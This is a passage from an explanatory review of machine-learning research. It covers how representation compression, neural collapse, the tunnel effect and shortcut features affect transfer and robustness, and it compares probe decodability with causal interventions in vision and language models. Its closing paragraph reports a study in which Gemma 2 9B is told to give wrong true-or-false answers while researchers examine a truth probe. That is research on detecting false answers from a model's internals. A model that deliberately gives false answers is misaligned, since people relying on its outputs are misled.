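In the first study, Chou and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. For each architecture and optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), they tried four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and three random starting points. All the networks had a training accuracy above 99% and a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last hidden layer to classify small photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. In two settings they used shrunken ImageNet photographs instead. Each network's transfer score was its probe's accuracy on new pictures from the same classes.

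They compared effective dimension and utility with several rival markers:

- *Participation ratio* is a simpler measure of dimension, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λs are the variances of a class along its main directions. It equals 10 if a class varies equally in ten directions and is close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance.
- *Numerical rank* counts the directions with at least a thousandth of the largest variance.
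- *NC1* measures *neural collapse*, the tendency of each class to shrink towards its average late in training. It compares the variance within classes with the variance between them, and a lower value means stronger collapse.
- *Sparsity*, as Chou and colleagues compute it, is the share of activations that are not zero.

The table gives correlations from the conference poster by Chou and colleagues between each measure and the transfer score. The last column covers all 16 combinations of architecture, optimizer and new dataset. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, and AdamW is an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

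| Marker | VGG19, SGD | ResNet-18, AdamW | DenseNet-121, SGD | Range over 16 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| Effective utility | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.62 to 0.94 |
| Participation ratio | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.20 to 0.94 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| NC1 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.53 | −0.50 to 0.89 |
| Sparsity | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.85 |
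| Test accuracy | −0.96 | 0.76 | −0.24 | −0.96 to 0.76 |

Test accuracy often correlates strongly with transfer, but the correlation is positive in all five AdamW settings and negative in nine of the eleven SGD settings. An engineer would need to know the sign for a particular setting before using test accuracy to choose a network. NC1 has a milder form of the same problem, with a negative correlation in three AdamW settings.

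The main advantage of the two new measures, effective dimension and utility, is consistency. They are always useful or nearly so, and their correlations with transfer never change sign. However, numerical rank did better for DenseNet-121 with SGD, and participation ratio matched or beat effective dimension in several settings. Chou and colleagues obtained similar correlations when they computed the markers on the training images instead of the test images.

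### Choosing between two sets of public weights

The second study used networks that other people had trained. The software library PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights for many architectures, and the second set normally has higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues examined 20 such pairs. They predicted that one set would transfer better if its effective dimension and utility were both higher than the other set's by more than the combined standard errors, and otherwise made no prediction. They then trained linear probes on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft, food and skin lesions.

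Their table lists 14 pairs with a prediction, which gives 126 comparisons. The prediction was right in 92 of them (73%). The usual rule of choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 40 of the same comparisons (32%). Chou and colleagues report 37% for this rule, which matches 67 correct answers across all 20 pairs. The poster adds a fifteenth pair with five correct predictions out of nine, which would lower the markers' score to 72%.

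The differences in transfer can be large. The table shows six of the pairs, with the first set of weights before the slash and the second after it.

| Architecture | Effective dimension | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on cars | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V3 | 13.07 / 10.06 | 74.0% / 75.3% | 53.3% / 50.0% | 7 of 9 |
| RegNet X 1.6GF | 11.35 / 9.19 | 77.0% / 79.7% | 54.0% / 40.5% | 8 of 9 |
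| Wide ResNet-50 | 9.19 / 10.59 | 78.5% / 81.6% | 42.3% / 47.5% | 8 of 9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 9.56 / 8.86 | 81.9% / 85.3% | 80.0% / 77.9% | 7 of 9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 9.56 / 6.49 | 85.2% / 88.1% | 84.2% / 87.2% | 4 of 9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 9.89 / 8.32 | 85.7% / 88.6% | 85.5% / 88.9% | 1 of 9 |

The last three rows are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. The markers were right in 12 of 27 comparisons for these networks and in 80 of 99 for the convolutional ones. For the first set of transformer weights, ImageNet training fitted only a linear classifier on top of a network pretrained on other pictures. For the second, it adjusted the whole network. In ViT-H/14, adjusting the whole network lowered the effective dimension and improved transfer on seven datasets, whereas the first study would suggest that more compression goes with worse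 transfer.

The 73% should also be compared with the result of always choosing the first set of weights, which would have been right in 85 comparisons, or 67%. The markers favoured the first set in 13 of the 14 pairs, so their whole advantage over that rule comes from the remaining pair, Wide ResNet-50. The markers did provide information, because nobody would have known in advance to follow the rule. But 14 pairs are a small sample, eight of them belong to the RegNet family, and the nine results within a pair are not independent.

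Many other markers did about as well. Chou and colleagues applied the same procedure to NC1, numerical rank, participation ratio and average within-class distance, alone or in pairs, and between 62% and 76% of the predictions were right. The evidence supports measures of compression in general more than it does effective dimension and utility in particular.

An engineer can't use these results to compare different architectures. MobileNet V3's first set of weights has the highest effective dimension in the full table and ViT-L/16's second set has the lowest, yet ViT-L/16 classifies cars far more accurately. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) reports that a differently defined effective dimension tracks ImageNet accuracy across 52 pretrained models. In most of Chou and colleagues' pairs, the more accurate weights have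 the lower dimension.

### Whether compression causes the poor transfer

The first study varied learning rate and weight decay, and either could affect compression and transfer separately. Earlier experiments came closer to changing only compression.

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses. They measured *class separation* as one minus the ratio of the average distance between pictures of the same class to the average distance between all pictures, so the value is 1 when each class collapses to a single point. Ordinary cross-entropy produced the lowest separation, 0.35, and the best average transfer to eight other datasets. Seven of the other losses improved ImageNet accuracy significantly, by up to 0.9 percentage points, but transferred worse. Across the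 losses, the rank correlation between separation and transfer was −0.93.

One of these losses has a *temperature* setting that controls how tightly training groups each class. As Kornblith and colleagues raised it from 0.04 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed close to 77.6%, while class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. Because the architecture and training data stayed the same and ImageNet accuracy barely changed, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation across unrelated networks. It does not completely isolate the effect of compression, because the temperature could change the representation in other ways.

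Kornblith and colleagues also retrained the ImageNet output layer on 40,000 labelled pictures and found that networks with greater class separation did better on this task. They describe such representations as overfitted to the training *classes*, because the compression that helps with those classes makes others harder to learn.

The pet dataset fits this explanation. Of its 37 breeds of cat and dog, 25 correspond directly to ImageNet classes, so most are not new to the network. It was the only dataset on which Kornblith and colleagues found that slightly greater separation helped. In Chou and colleagues' table, the markers correctly predicted which weights were better for pets in only 4 of 14 pairs, compared with 12 for cars and 13 for flowers. A forecast of poor transfer therefore depends on how much the new task requires distinctions that the old classes did not.

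Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, changed compression differently. They replaced batch normalization, which rescales activations using the other pictures in a training batch, with a method that treats each picture separately. NC1 in the layer used for transfer rose from 1.40 to 2.18, meaning less collapse. The average error on new classes fell from 52.0% to 41.9%, while the error on the training classes barely changed. But the statistics batch normalization collects from familiar pictures may not suit unfamiliar ones, so replacing it could improve transfer even if reducing collapse had no effect.

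Their results also show that compression can help a network recognise when a picture belongs to none of its training classes. In a VGG17 network, a strongly collapsed late layer had a 66.4% error on new classes, compared with 41.9% for an earlier, less collapsed layer. But with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the collapsed layer wrongly accepted 65.1% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 87.6% for the earlier layer. An engineer who wants a system to refuse unfamiliar inputs might therefore prefer the network that transfers worse.

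Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse can help a network learn new classes from a few examples. Their theory assumes that the old and new classes come from the same distribution of classes, and that training includes many classes with many pictures of each. A network that has learned to separate hundreds of kinds of animal has probably learned distinctions that also separate the next kind, and tight clusters make it easier to locate a class from a few examples. Training on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 requires far fewer such distinctions. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) adds that the theory's upper limit on the error can be very large even when the actual error is small.

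*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) suggests a way to combine the two views by linking good transfer from a few examples to collapse only along the directions that matter for a decision. In the earlier example, a network could place all discs close together along the direction that separates them from squares while spreading them out by size along another. A single measure of total compression does not show which directions a network has compressed.

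### New classes and familiar ones

In all these transfer tests, the researchers gave the network a new output layer and trained it on labelled examples of the new task. A network that keeps a core variable without using it could therefore score well on these tests and still misgeneralize under a shift where its original output layer stays in place.

The lost variables also differ from a core variable because they did not help with the training task. A network that sorts shapes, for example, does not need to keep the size of a disc. Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments had already shown that training suppresses such variables. Chou and colleagues add evidence that the total suppression varies between equally accurate networks, and that an engineer can estimate it without identifying any of the variables.

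They also tested the networks on a shift that keeps the classes the same. They kept the original output layers and altered CIFAR-10 pictures with noise, fog, brightness changes and other corruptions. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance on these pictures, although it did not always work. The link between compression and failure did not hold for these pictures. Similarly, Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice of training loss affected accuracy on shifted versions of the ImageNet classes much less than it affected transfer to new classes.

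Untrained networks have a very high effective dimension but generalize badly, so high dimension is a good sign only among networks that have learned the training task about equally well. Chou and colleagues restrict their interpretation to such networks.

Chou and colleagues suggest that low dimension and utility indicate reliance on a small set of features, as in shortcut learning. That is possible, but none of their experiments set a known shortcut against a core variable. A network can compress its classes equally far by keeping only the shortcut or only the core variable, as the coloured shapes in the information bottleneck dispute showed. In their poster, they leave a rigorous connection between shortcuts and compression to future work.

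Fine-tuning the whole network can often repair this kind of poor transfer. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on flowers and cars, the two sets of weights in each pair reached similar accuracy, though the first sometimes learned faster at the start. Kornblith and colleagues likewise found little difference between networks trained with different losses after full fine-tuning. The losses had mainly changed the last few layers, which are also the layers that fine-tuning changes most. The markers are therefore most useful to someone who plans to keep a network frozen.

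### Predictors that can see the shifted inputs

An engineer with pictures from the new environment, even unlabeled ones, might expect to make better forecasts. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods that use such pictures, on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets where the models' original classes still apply. One method finds a confidence threshold on familiar data, then predicts that accuracy will equal the share of shifted inputs above that threshold. Another bases its prediction on how often different models agree.

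For each dataset, Yu and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the models' actual accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, nine of the ten methods had correlations above 0.7. Correlations were much lower on three datasets with strong shortcuts. They averaged 0.06 on Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut for the kind of bird, 0.04 on CelebA, where a person's sex is a shortcut for hair colour, and −0.25 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays.

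Nine methods again exceeded 0.7 on NICO++, which also varies the background, so a change of background does not by itself cause this failure. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts, which can make a model confident and wrong. For example, a model that has learned to associate blond hair with women may confidently classify a blond man as not blond, so a method based on confidence will predict high accuracy. As a check, they tested five of the methods on single categories of another dataset, where the groups did not come from a strong shortcut. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79.

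One method did worse than guessing on Waterbirds, where its correlation with accuracy was −0.96. It compares the mix of labels a model predicts on the shifted pictures with the true mix in familiar data, and treats a close match as a sign of accuracy. The shifted test set contains only waterbirds photographed against land, whereas most birds in the familiar data are landbirds. A model that follows the background calls most of these waterbirds landbirds, which resembles the familiar mix, so the method rates it above a model that labels every bird correctly.

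These correlations are not directly comparable with those of Chou and colleagues. Yu and colleagues ranked models of different architectures together, which they note is harder than ranking models with the same architecture, and they scored each model's own answers on familiar classes. For transfer to new classes, a few unlabelled pictures may help more. In *Neural Coherence*, Guiroy, Richter and colleagues (2025) choose among versions of a network saved during training by tracking how its activations change on familiar and new pictures. They pick the version saved when the two sets of activations begin to move in opposite directions, and report good choices with as few as five unlabelled pictures from the new task. Unlike Chou and colleagues' markers, this method requires knowing where the network will be used.

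## Waterbirds: failure with the right variable still in the last layer

Some forecasts of accuracy fail on Waterbirds even when they use the shifted pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made this dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. A network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core variable and the background is the shortcut. The training set has 4,795 pictures.

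| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these pictures and wrong on all 240 exceptions. Average accuracy hides this kind of failure, because getting every waterbird on land wrong would lower it by only 1.2 points on the training set. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups. Their standard network, a ResNet-50, had an average accuracy of 97.3% on new pictures but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. It classified every training picture correctly, so it had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

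### Retraining only the last layer

The network might have lost the bird, or it might have kept the bird and given the background too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this as follows:

1. Train the whole network in the usual way.
2. Discard the final linear layer and freeze all the others.
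3. Take every validation picture from the smallest group, and the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Train a new linear layer on the frozen activations for these pictures. Repeat with ten random selections and average the weights.

In the balanced selection, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so the background no longer predicts the label. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CivilComments, the model classifies online comments as toxic or not.

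| Dataset | Shortcut | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Sex | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Mentions of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps when it matches the bird 95% of the time. Sagawa and colleagues' method trains the whole network to reduce the loss of the worst group. It reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and was within about three points of last-layer retraining on the other datasets.

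The frozen layers must have kept information about the bird, because the new layer could not have reached 92.9% accuracy on every group without it. The original output layer also used this information to some extent. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by testing networks, without retraining them, on images of birds against a plain grey background.

| Training pictures | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
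|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds could recognise them once the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a picture's class scores were close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network therefore kept and used information about the bird, but the background could outweigh it. For example, if a duck adds 2 to the "waterbird" score and a forest subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the network classifies the picture as "landbird". On a grey background, the same duck scores 2 and is classified correctly.

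These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so they may not have learned the relevant features from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a shortcut, the digit 0 or 1, in the top half and an object that was harder to recognize in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, the networks got every picture in the worst group wrong. A linear classifier trained on balanced pictures could still recover the bottom object well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. When the digit didn't match the label in 1% of the networks' training pictures, the classifier could recover cars and trucks too.

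Retraining does not always recover so much. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on pictures with altered textures, it classified by shape rather than texture 34.0% of the time, up from 21.4%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained entirely on such pictures. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that the retrained models remained susceptible to shortcuts. The method can also fail if the rare group changes after retraining. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a substantial drop in performance on coloured digits in that case.

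### Classifiers on earlier layers

If the last hidden layer has lost some useful information, an earlier layer may still have it. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to each layer. In one set of experiments, they used only the original training data, which still contained the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy after the shift. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with more than one shortcut.

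| Dataset | Last hidden layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

Despite these differences, the last hidden layer held almost the same usable information about the core variable, the bird, as the layer before it. When Uselis and Oh trained the classifiers on balanced Waterbirds pictures instead, the last hidden layer reached 93.9% and the layer before it 94.0%. But a classifier trained on the original pictures was more likely to rely on the background if it used the last layer.

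Other datasets do show a loss in the last layer. When the classifiers were trained on plenty of shifted data, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the last by 16.8 points on coloured digits, 6.3 on MultiCelebA, 6.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and 1.6 on corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures. For vision transformers, the differences on the three datasets tested ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 points, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the architecture.

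Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layer is too specialised to the training pictures, possibly because the network has memorised the exceptions. To check, they compared the average squared distance between training and test pictures of the same group with that among the training pictures alone. If the first is 15 and the second is 10, their sensitivity score is |1 − 15/10| = 0.5. On CelebA and MultiCelebA, the rare groups had higher scores in the last hidden layer than in earlier ones. A new classifier trained on that layer can fit the training exceptions and still misclassify new examples of the same kind.

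The best layer varied between datasets, and Uselis and Oh chose it using shifted validation pictures. Always using the second-to-last hidden layer would have worked nearly as well on Waterbirds (86.7%), although they also used those pictures to tune the classifiers.

### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found that later layers can remove information that would help with new classes. They divide a network into an *extractor*, the early layers that make the training classes linearly separable, and a *tunnel*, the later layers that mostly compress the result. The tunnel begins where a linear probe first reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, which was layer 7 in a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Over the remaining layers, the number of directions with appreciable variance fell to about ten, the number of classes.

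They then trained probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100 that the network had not seen. In most of their experiments, accuracy was highest just before the tunnel and fell within it.

In another experiment, they trained a network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Its accuracy on the first five fell from 92.0% to 50.8%. A new linear classifier trained on the first five classes reached 74.4% when attached directly to the extractor, but only 56.1% when the activations first passed through the tunnel. The extractor was the same in both cases, so the tunnel had made the old classes harder to separate.

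The effect turned out to be less general than Masarczyk and colleagues proposed. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks and compared probe accuracy at the last hidden layer with accuracy at the best layer. If the best layer reaches 60% and the last 45%, the network retains 75% of its performance. Of the 64 networks, 39 had strong tunnels (less than 80% retained), 13 had medium tunnels, 8 had weak ones and 4 had almost none.

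Training on more classes, larger pictures, or randomly cropped and flipped pictures weakened the tunnel. Cropping and flipping raised the average share retained from 64% to 78%. Among eight widely used ImageNet networks, only the two ResNet-50s had tunnels, and these were weak. When Harun and colleagues repeated the two-task experiment on 100 ImageNet classes, the network recovered more of the first task with the tunnel than without it. They propose that sufficiently varied training data removes the tunnel altogether.

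Both papers tested new classes, as did the experiments on compressed classes, so their results do not show whether a tunnel also removes a core variable. Harun and colleagues note that nobody had yet tested for tunnels on datasets with shortcuts.

### Dividing the error among the layers

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov examined a shortcut layer by layer. They made one version of Waterbirds with random backgrounds and another in which 127 of every 128 pictures had a background matching the bird. On pictures with random backgrounds, a ResNet-18 trained on the first version had an error rate of 2.1% and one trained on the second had 18.2%, so the shortcut added 16.1 percentage points.

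To divide these points among the layers, they built hybrid networks, in which the early layers learned from one version and the later layers from the other. They measured two things:

- *Forgetting* is the extra error that remains when the early layers learn from the shortcut data and the later layers from the random backgrounds. The later layers have no reason to prefer the background, so any extra error must come from what the early layers provide.
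- *Encoding* is the error avoided when the early layers learn from random backgrounds and the later layers from the shortcut data. It measures how much the early layers had made the background easier to use.

Encoding built up gradually through the network, with almost none in the final linear layer. That layer accounted for 67% of the forgetting, and the block of layers before it for 29%. These shares imply that the error would fall from 18.2% to about 7.5% if only the final layer learned from random backgrounds, and to about 2.9% if the preceding block did too. Most of the damage was therefore in the output weights, but about a third was in the representation they received.

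A digit pasted into the corner of a photograph affected earlier layers than the link between sex and hair colour in CelebA did. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that the best layers to retrain depend on the dataset and the architecture.

### Four sources of error

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, give a procedure for deciding what went wrong. They consider networks that learn from several sources, such as hospitals, and then meet a new one. The procedure needs four error rates:

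- *a* is the network's error on the training sources.
- *b* is the error on the new source of the best linear classifier for that source alone, using the network's last hidden layer.
- *c* is the error on the new source of the best single linear classifier for all the sources together.
- *d* is the network's own error on the new source.

The four parts of the error are *a*, *b − a*, *c − b* and *d − c*, which add up to *d*. Suppose four networks each have 30% error on the new source.

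| a | b | c | d | Largest part | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 26% | 28% | 30% | a = 24 | Underfitting: the network did not learn the training task |
| 2% | 25% | 27% | 30% | b − a = 23 | Inseparability: no linear classifier can separate the new classes well |
| 2% | 5% | 26% | 30% | c − b = 21 | Misalignment: the new classes are separable, but not by a classifier that also fits the old sources |
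| 2% | 5% | 9% | 30% | d − c = 21 | Classifier failure: one classifier would work for all sources, but training found another |

Retraining the last layer on all the sources would repair most of the error in the final network. In the third network, an engineer could use a separate output layer for the new source. The second network needs changes to its earlier layers, and the first needs better training.

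Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds network resembles the last row. Its worst-group error was 25.1%, and a single linear layer shared by all four groups reduced that to 7.1%, so the choice of classifier accounted for at least 18 percentage points of the error.

The procedure can give the wrong diagnosis when a shortcut reverses. Suppose the new source contains only waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and the network has kept only information about the background. A classifier for this source alone can label every land picture "waterbird" and make no mistakes. The value of *b* is then zero, so the procedure indicates misalignment even though the network has discarded the information about the bird. A balanced set of pictures avoids this problem.

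The same caution applies to one of Galstyan and colleagues' results. They gave each digit a different colour in each source and found that most methods had error rates above 80% on new sources, even though the digits remained separable within each source. They attribute the error to misalignment, classifier failure or both. But colour alone could separate the digits within a source, so the networks may not have kept the digits' shapes.

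On slides of lymph nodes from five hospitals, inseparability was the largest part of the error for the networks that performed well. On one hospital's slides, the balance changed during training, with classifier failure the largest part in the first passes through the data. Galstyan and colleagues then froze a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only a linear layer on the slides. The error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The two networks also differed in architecture and pretraining, so freezing may not explain the whole improvement.

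### What an engineer can compute beforehand

All these diagnoses use pictures in which the shortcut fails, so they explain a failure that an engineer could already have measured rather than predict it. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) strengthens this objection by finding that retraining helps mainly because the retraining data has a better balance of groups. With the same balance as in the original training set, retraining did not improve on the original network. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues had first suspected that retraining works by undoing the collapse of each class towards its average, but they found little sign of such collapse after the usual amount of training.

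However, Waterbirds has 240 exceptions in its training set. An engineer who has labelled the backgrounds and kept some exceptions out of training can measure worst-group accuracy and retrain the last layer before deployment. The exceptions must be new to the network, because Sagawa and colleagues' network correctly classified all the ones it had trained on. The estimates will also be rough, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points for 56 new waterbirds on land and a true accuracy of 75%.

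When the backgrounds are unlabeled, the network's mistakes can help find the exceptions, which are birds on unusual backgrounds. One method that Hill and colleagues examined, automatic feature reweighting, retrains the last layer on held-out data and weights each example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the original network gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, a picture with p = 0.1 counts about 30 times as much as one with p = 0.95. If most of the low probabilities belong to the exceptions, this roughly balances the groups. The method cannot balance them if the held-out data contain no exceptions.

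An engineer with data from several sources could instead hold one out and treat it as the new environment. Galstyan and colleagues checked whether accuracy on one unseen source tracked accuracy on another during training. The correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.98 on coloured digits, depending on the training method, and was essentially zero on the hospital slides. So a diagnosis of the network's failure at one hospital may not apply at another.

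Another option is to probe for the source itself, which needs no data from the new environment. In *OOD-Probe*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) trained networks with 22 methods and measured how accurately a linear probe could identify which training source a picture came from. On three of the four datasets, higher probe accuracy generally went with higher accuracy on the new source, although one might expect a network that ignores the source to generalize better. On the fourth, which combines photographs from four existing collections, the correlations were mostly negative. An engineer therefore can't tell from the probe score alone whether to expect better or worse performance on a new dataset.

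## Answers that are decodable but ignored

The Waterbirds networks kept and used information about the bird, but gave it too little weight. A network can also hold information that has no effect on its answer, at least at the layer where a probe finds it. Researchers have looked for such cases by comparing what probes can decode with how the network's answer changes when they alter the activations.

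### Erasing grammar from BERT

Elazar and colleagues erased six linguistic properties from BERT's final representations and measured how often the model still correctly predicted the word at each position. The input included the word itself, so the unaltered model was correct 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
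|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity label | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read phrase boundaries well, but erasing them did not hurt performance. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was about 0.09, though six is too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

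BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries by this point. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and erased the boundaries from earlier layers, the erasure had the largest effect in the middle layers. A variable that is ignored at one layer may therefore have been used at an earlier one.

### Counting squares and rectangles

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles. The network keeps a list of activations, called a *token*, for each patch of the picture. An additional CLS token collects information from the whole picture and produces the answer. The network counted up to ten objects in new pictures without errors.

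Using one picture of a square and a rectangle and another of only the square, Huang and Chang copied the square's token from the model's run on the first picture into its run on the second. This is an interchange intervention, also known as *activation patching*. The square is the same in both pictures, so the copied token can add only information it has gathered from the rest of the first picture. In the middle layers, copying the token changed the answer from one to two, and copying in the other direction changed it from two to one. Copying had no effect in the final layers.

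Linear probes, by contrast, read the count poorly from object tokens in the middle layers but with over 90% accuracy in the final ones. Probes could read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but replacing that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention, which moves information between tokens, was still adding information to the CLS token in the middle layers and had stopped taking it from the object tokens by the final ones.

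The middle layers show that a weak probe result does not always mean the network has lost the information. Copying a token changed the count, so the token must have held some information related to it. That information was probably rough. When Huang and Chang removed two of three objects, copying the remaining object's token from the original picture raised the answer from one to two, but never to three.

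This was a single network, tested on 20 pairs of pictures. It also made no errors, so the unused copies of the count did not hurt its accuracy.

### Wrong answers with the right one still readable

A model can also fail while leaving information unused. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave language models prompts that assign one word to a first key and another word to a second, then ask for the first word. Filler text follows each assignment and repeats the wrong word 12 times. Qwen2.5-3B was right 99.9% of the time with 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of filler, but 10.7% of the time with 256.

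Some of the model's wrong answers were outside the set of about 50 candidate words, and the rest were incorrect candidates from that set. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer to predict the correct word, then scored it on the errors where the model chose an incorrect candidate. The table comes from a separate set of trials, in which the model did slightly better at 256 tokens.

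| Question | Filler | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on wrong-candidate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word assigned to the first of two keys | 256 tokens | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Same | 512 tokens | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| First of three words assigned to one key | 256 tokens | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| Same | 512 tokens | 0.0% | 12.4% |

Guessing would be right about 2% of the time. In the first row, a linear probe recovered the right word from the last layer on about three-quarters of the model's errors. As with last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, a different linear readout of the same activations would have corrected many of these errors. In the other rows, the probe also failed on most of the errors, so the model may have lost the word or kept it in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

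Karim and colleagues also restated the correct assignment every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model could evidently do the task when the assignment was close by. But each restatement supplies the assignment again, so the improvement does not show that the model still had it in the original trials.

A check for lost variables would miss the failures in which the word remained readable. Probe accuracy also misranks the settings, because the model did worse in the second row than in the third although the probe did slightly better. Karim and colleagues propose dividing the information about the correct word in the answer by the information about it in the hidden state. A low ratio identifies this kind of failure, but the ratio is not a marker, because calculating it requires the model's answers under the difficult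 conditions.

### Directions that decode well but steer badly

The direction from which a probe reads a variable may have little influence, even when the network uses that variable. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, examined how models represent relations such as Paris being part of France. They estimated a direction for each parent concept, such as France, then decoded an item's parent by finding the direction that best matched the item's representation. To test whether these directions had a causal effect, they subtracted the France direction from the representation of Paris and added the Germany direction. They counted the test as a success if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

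The table gives averages over five domains (locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics), with organisms also shown separately.

| Model | Parent decoded | Steering succeeded | Organisms: decoded | Organisms: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85% | 57% | 90% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 49% | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% | 41% | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78% | 30% | 80% | 12% |

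Decoding worked well in all four models, but steering was much weaker in Qwen3 14B. Sakata and colleagues kept only examples for which the models could name the parent, so Qwen3 14B must have had some way of using the relation. Its low steering figure means only that these directions gave little control over its answers.

Directions estimated in one domain often decoded parents in another, but steering with them worked much less well there. A causal test in the original domain may therefore be weak evidence of how the model uses the same kind of relation elsewhere.

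Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch inside a single probe. They told Gemma 2 9B to give the wrong true-or-false answer and examined a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which approximates the activations as a sum of features, only a few of them active at a time. They ranked its 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

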